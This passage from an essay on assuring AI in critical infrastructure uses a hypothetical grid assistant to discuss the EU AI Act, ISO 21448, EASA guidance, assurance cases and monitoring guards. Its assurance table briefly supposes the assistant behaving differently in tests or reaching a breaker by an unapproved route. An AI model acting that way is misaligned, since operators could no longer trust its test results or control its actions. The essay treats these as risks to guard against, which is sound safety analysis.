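Officials also don't always follow the guidance they have. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those principles come from a memo and are not binding. The office that helps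 teach them was allowed to hire ten people but had filled only three posts.

### The EU's "intended purpose"

The EU's AI Act ties most of the evidence it requires to a system's "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider, usually the company that develops the system, describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider of a high-risk system must identify the risks of that use and of foreseeable misuse, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand.

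The EU's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in electricity supply. If the grid assistant's documents gave its purpose as "relieving overloaded lines within network limits", the company could show that it does this well. The tests would cover the operator's wish to keep the hospital supplied only if the company had identified a power cut at the hospital as a risk. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, companies can generally assess such systems themselves, without an outside body.

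The Act leaves the rest largely to human oversight. The company must design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must assign the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties let an operator catch an action that defeats the operator's purpose, but they don't require anyone to measure how often operators do so. Kroll and Berzins (2022) warn in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective, because they lose track of which mode the system is in, tire of alarms or lose skills they no longer practise. A company could plant errors and measure how often operators catch them.

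None of these duties applies yet to a new grid assistant. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

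### When nothing has broken

Traditional safety standards deal mainly with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. But the grid assistant can cut off the hospital even when every part works as designed. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It requires the developer to show that no unreasonable risk remains from gaps in the specification, limits on what the system can do, or foreseeable misuse.

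The standard sorts driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Analysis and testing should reduce the known hazards and uncover unknown ones. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI agents. The developer defines the conditions in which the agent may operate, and the system has to detect when those conditions no longer hold and switch to a safe fallback. For the grid assistant, an unexpected drop in solar output might trigger a return to manual control.

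This comes closer to validation than the AI Act's tests do, because the developer has to question the specification as well as meet it. It still doesn't test whether the system does what any particular person intended. For example, the standard doesn't cover the fault in a car that drives its passenger safely to the wrong town.

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Gaps*, use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they can specify for it. They attribute it partly to the complexity of the system and its surroundings, and partly to handing decisions from people to machines. A control room could tell a human operator to "keep essential customers supplied", because the operator can work out during an emergency that a care home with patients on ventilators is essential. When a machine takes over, somebody has to decide beforehand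 which customers are essential or give the machine a reliable way to work it out.

Burton and colleagues connect this gap to gaps in moral responsibility and legal liability. If the assistant cuts off the care home, the operator may have had no real control over the decision, and the engineers may have met every written requirement. This makes it hard to decide fairly who should be held responsible.

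Machine learning widens the gap because much of the specification is only implicit in the training data. Kroll and Berzins ask, "without an explicit specification, what does one validate or verify against?" Bounds on behaviour, like those in Rafy's grid gate, only partly solve this problem because they depend on assumptions that can stop being true.

### Goals in aviation guidance

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, pays more attention to the person using the system. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning distinguishes AI that assists a person, AI that works in a team with a person, and AI that acts largely by itself. A company seeking approval has to describe the operation, divide the tasks between person and machine, and define the conditions of use. It also has to provide evidence about the training data and the learning process, a requirement EASA calls learning assurance. In November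 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness for consultation.

For AI that works in a team with a person, the paper separates cooperation, where the system helps users reach their own goal, from collaboration, where both work towards a shared one. These definitions therefore take account of an air traffic controller's goal, which the AI Act's definition of intended purpose does not. But a company that describes the controller's goal in its application is only making a claim about what controllers want. To test that claim, it would need evidence from controllers at work or from an exam like Project Bluebird's.

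### Building an assurance case for the grid assistant

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Many industries call it a safety case. It breaks a top claim into smaller and smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It must also show why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the top one.

For the grid assistant, the top claim could be: "In this control room, with this version of the assistant, at most one line overload in 1,000 leads to an executed action that the responsible operator would have rejected, given what anyone could have known at the time." Three smaller claims might support it:

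| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification:** the written limits rule out the actions operators would reject | Two operators separately list what must not happen; a panel compares the lists with customer records and past incidents | A repair crew is on a line, and only the operator who took the phone call knows |
| **Behaviour:** the assistant chooses actions that relieve the line and stay within the limits | Simulated emergencies, blind assessment by operators, and a proof about the gate that checks commands | The lines can carry less than their recorded ratings, or the assistant acts differently in tests |
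| **Execution:** the equipment carries out exactly the action that the operator approved | Single-use approvals, and current measurements on the feeders after each operation | A breaker has the wrong label, or the assistant can reach it by another route |

If all three claims hold during an overload, the action should be acceptable. A failure therefore requires at least one of them to be false, which gives:

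failure rate ≤ specification gaps + bad choices + wrong executions

Suppose the engineers allow 0.5 failures per 1,000 overloads for the specification, 0.3 for behaviour and 0.2 for execution. If n cases produce no failures, a rule of thumb puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 3/n, with 95% confidence. The engineers would therefore need about 6,000 cases without a failure for the specification, 10,000 for behaviour and 15,000 for execution. All three bounds would hold together with at least 85% confidence.

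The execution figure is the easiest to support, even though it needs the most cases, because control rooms also operate breakers in routine work and instruments record the results. Simulation can supply many of the cases for behaviour. The specification is harder to support because a control room with 20 overloads a year would take 300 years to collect 6,000, and records from other control rooms are weak evidence because their hospitals and crews are different. Operators can review simulated overloads instead, but the simulation will include a repair crew only if its designer thought of one.

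Engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine a claim. The thousands of successful simulations don't resolve the doubt about the repair crew, because none included a crew. The engineers could connect the assistant to the system that records maintenance work, or narrow the top claim to lines where nobody is working. They should record either change in the case, along with any remaining doubt.

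The target of one in 1,000 is also a judgement. According to the National Academies report on machine learning, the risk society will tolerate depends on the use, so a commercial aircraft and a military one can have different limits. Existing standards express reliability as safety integrity levels, with traffic lights perhaps at level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls at level 4. For a safety function that is needed only occasionally, the widely used standard IEC 61508 requires a failure probability below one in ten at level 1 and below one in 10,000 at level 4. But these levels measure only how reliably a function meets its specification.

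### Why the AI component is not enough

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) argues for assuring the whole system and trusting the AI inside it as little as possible. Assurance here means justifying a claim that harmful behaviour will be very rare, for example no more than once in a million demands. Testing alone can't support such a claim, so engineers also need to understand why the system works. Engineers can't yet understand machine learning well enough for this, because its behaviour is shaped by training and its inner workings are opaque.

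Their solution is to surround the AI with simpler components that monitor it and that engineers can assure by conventional methods. Suppose the grid assistant proposes an unsafe action in one decision out of 100. Rafy's gate let through 5.63% of unsafe actions when load measurements were wrong, which would leave about one unsafe action in 1,800 decisions. When the lines' true ratings were lower than the recorded ones, it let through 30.09%, or about one in 330 decisions. The gate therefore helps greatly even with a mediocre AI system, but how much depends on the accuracy of data from outside the AI.

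Some guards need machine learning themselves, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road. Bloomfield and Rushby would put further guards around these, with conventional guards as the last layer, and accept that some systems also need assurance of the AI component.

They also warn against drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. Many serious accidents happen when components each meet their requirements but interact in ways nobody anticipated. An assurance case for switching software alone, for example, would not have covered the gas sites that lost power in Texas in 2021. The National Academies report adds that the traditional development process, which moves from requirements through design to testing, has difficulty capturing how people create or prevent harm. The boundary should therefore also include the operator who takes the phone call about the repair crew.

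The argument for guarding the AI is convincing for preventing specified harms but less complete for meeting the expert's intent. A guard needs a well-defined requirement to enforce, so it has the same semantic gap as any other specification. A guard that only blocks actions also can't find a good one, and if it rejects every proposal, the line keeps overheating. Evidence about the AI component's own choices is therefore still needed.

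### When the case confirms what its authors hoped

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the case had missed serious dangers that a careful one should have caught. Many involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the case as paperwork. The contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards open and did not make this clear when it presented the work as complete.

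Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who traces most software accidents to bad requirements, argues that assurance cases encourage biased searches for evidence. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence against it. She would rather have analysts look for ways the system could be dangerous. Her objection is especially serious for AI, because developers can choose among many benchmarks and present the ones their system passed. Kroll and Berzins found that assurance cases for AI were still ad hoc in 2022, so reviewers had little established practice to compare them with.

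Fixed rules also have a weakness, because companies can comply with them without thinking about the particular dangers of their own operations. Partly for this reason, Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. Few detailed rules exist for AI agents on a power grid. Al-Refai and colleagues found no standard way to evaluate whether such agents are trustworthy, and they propose graded certification like that in aviation. Until something like it exists, an assurance case at least gives critics an explicit argument to challenge.

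Critics of a safety case need independence and authority. A grid company could provide both by paying outside reviewers to look for defeaters (reasons the case might be wrong), fixing the pass marks before testing starts, and letting the reviewers block deployment. It could also test the reviewers by removing the hospital from a copy of the specification and asking them to assess the altered case. If most of them approve it, their approval of the real case is weak evidence that the limits are complete.
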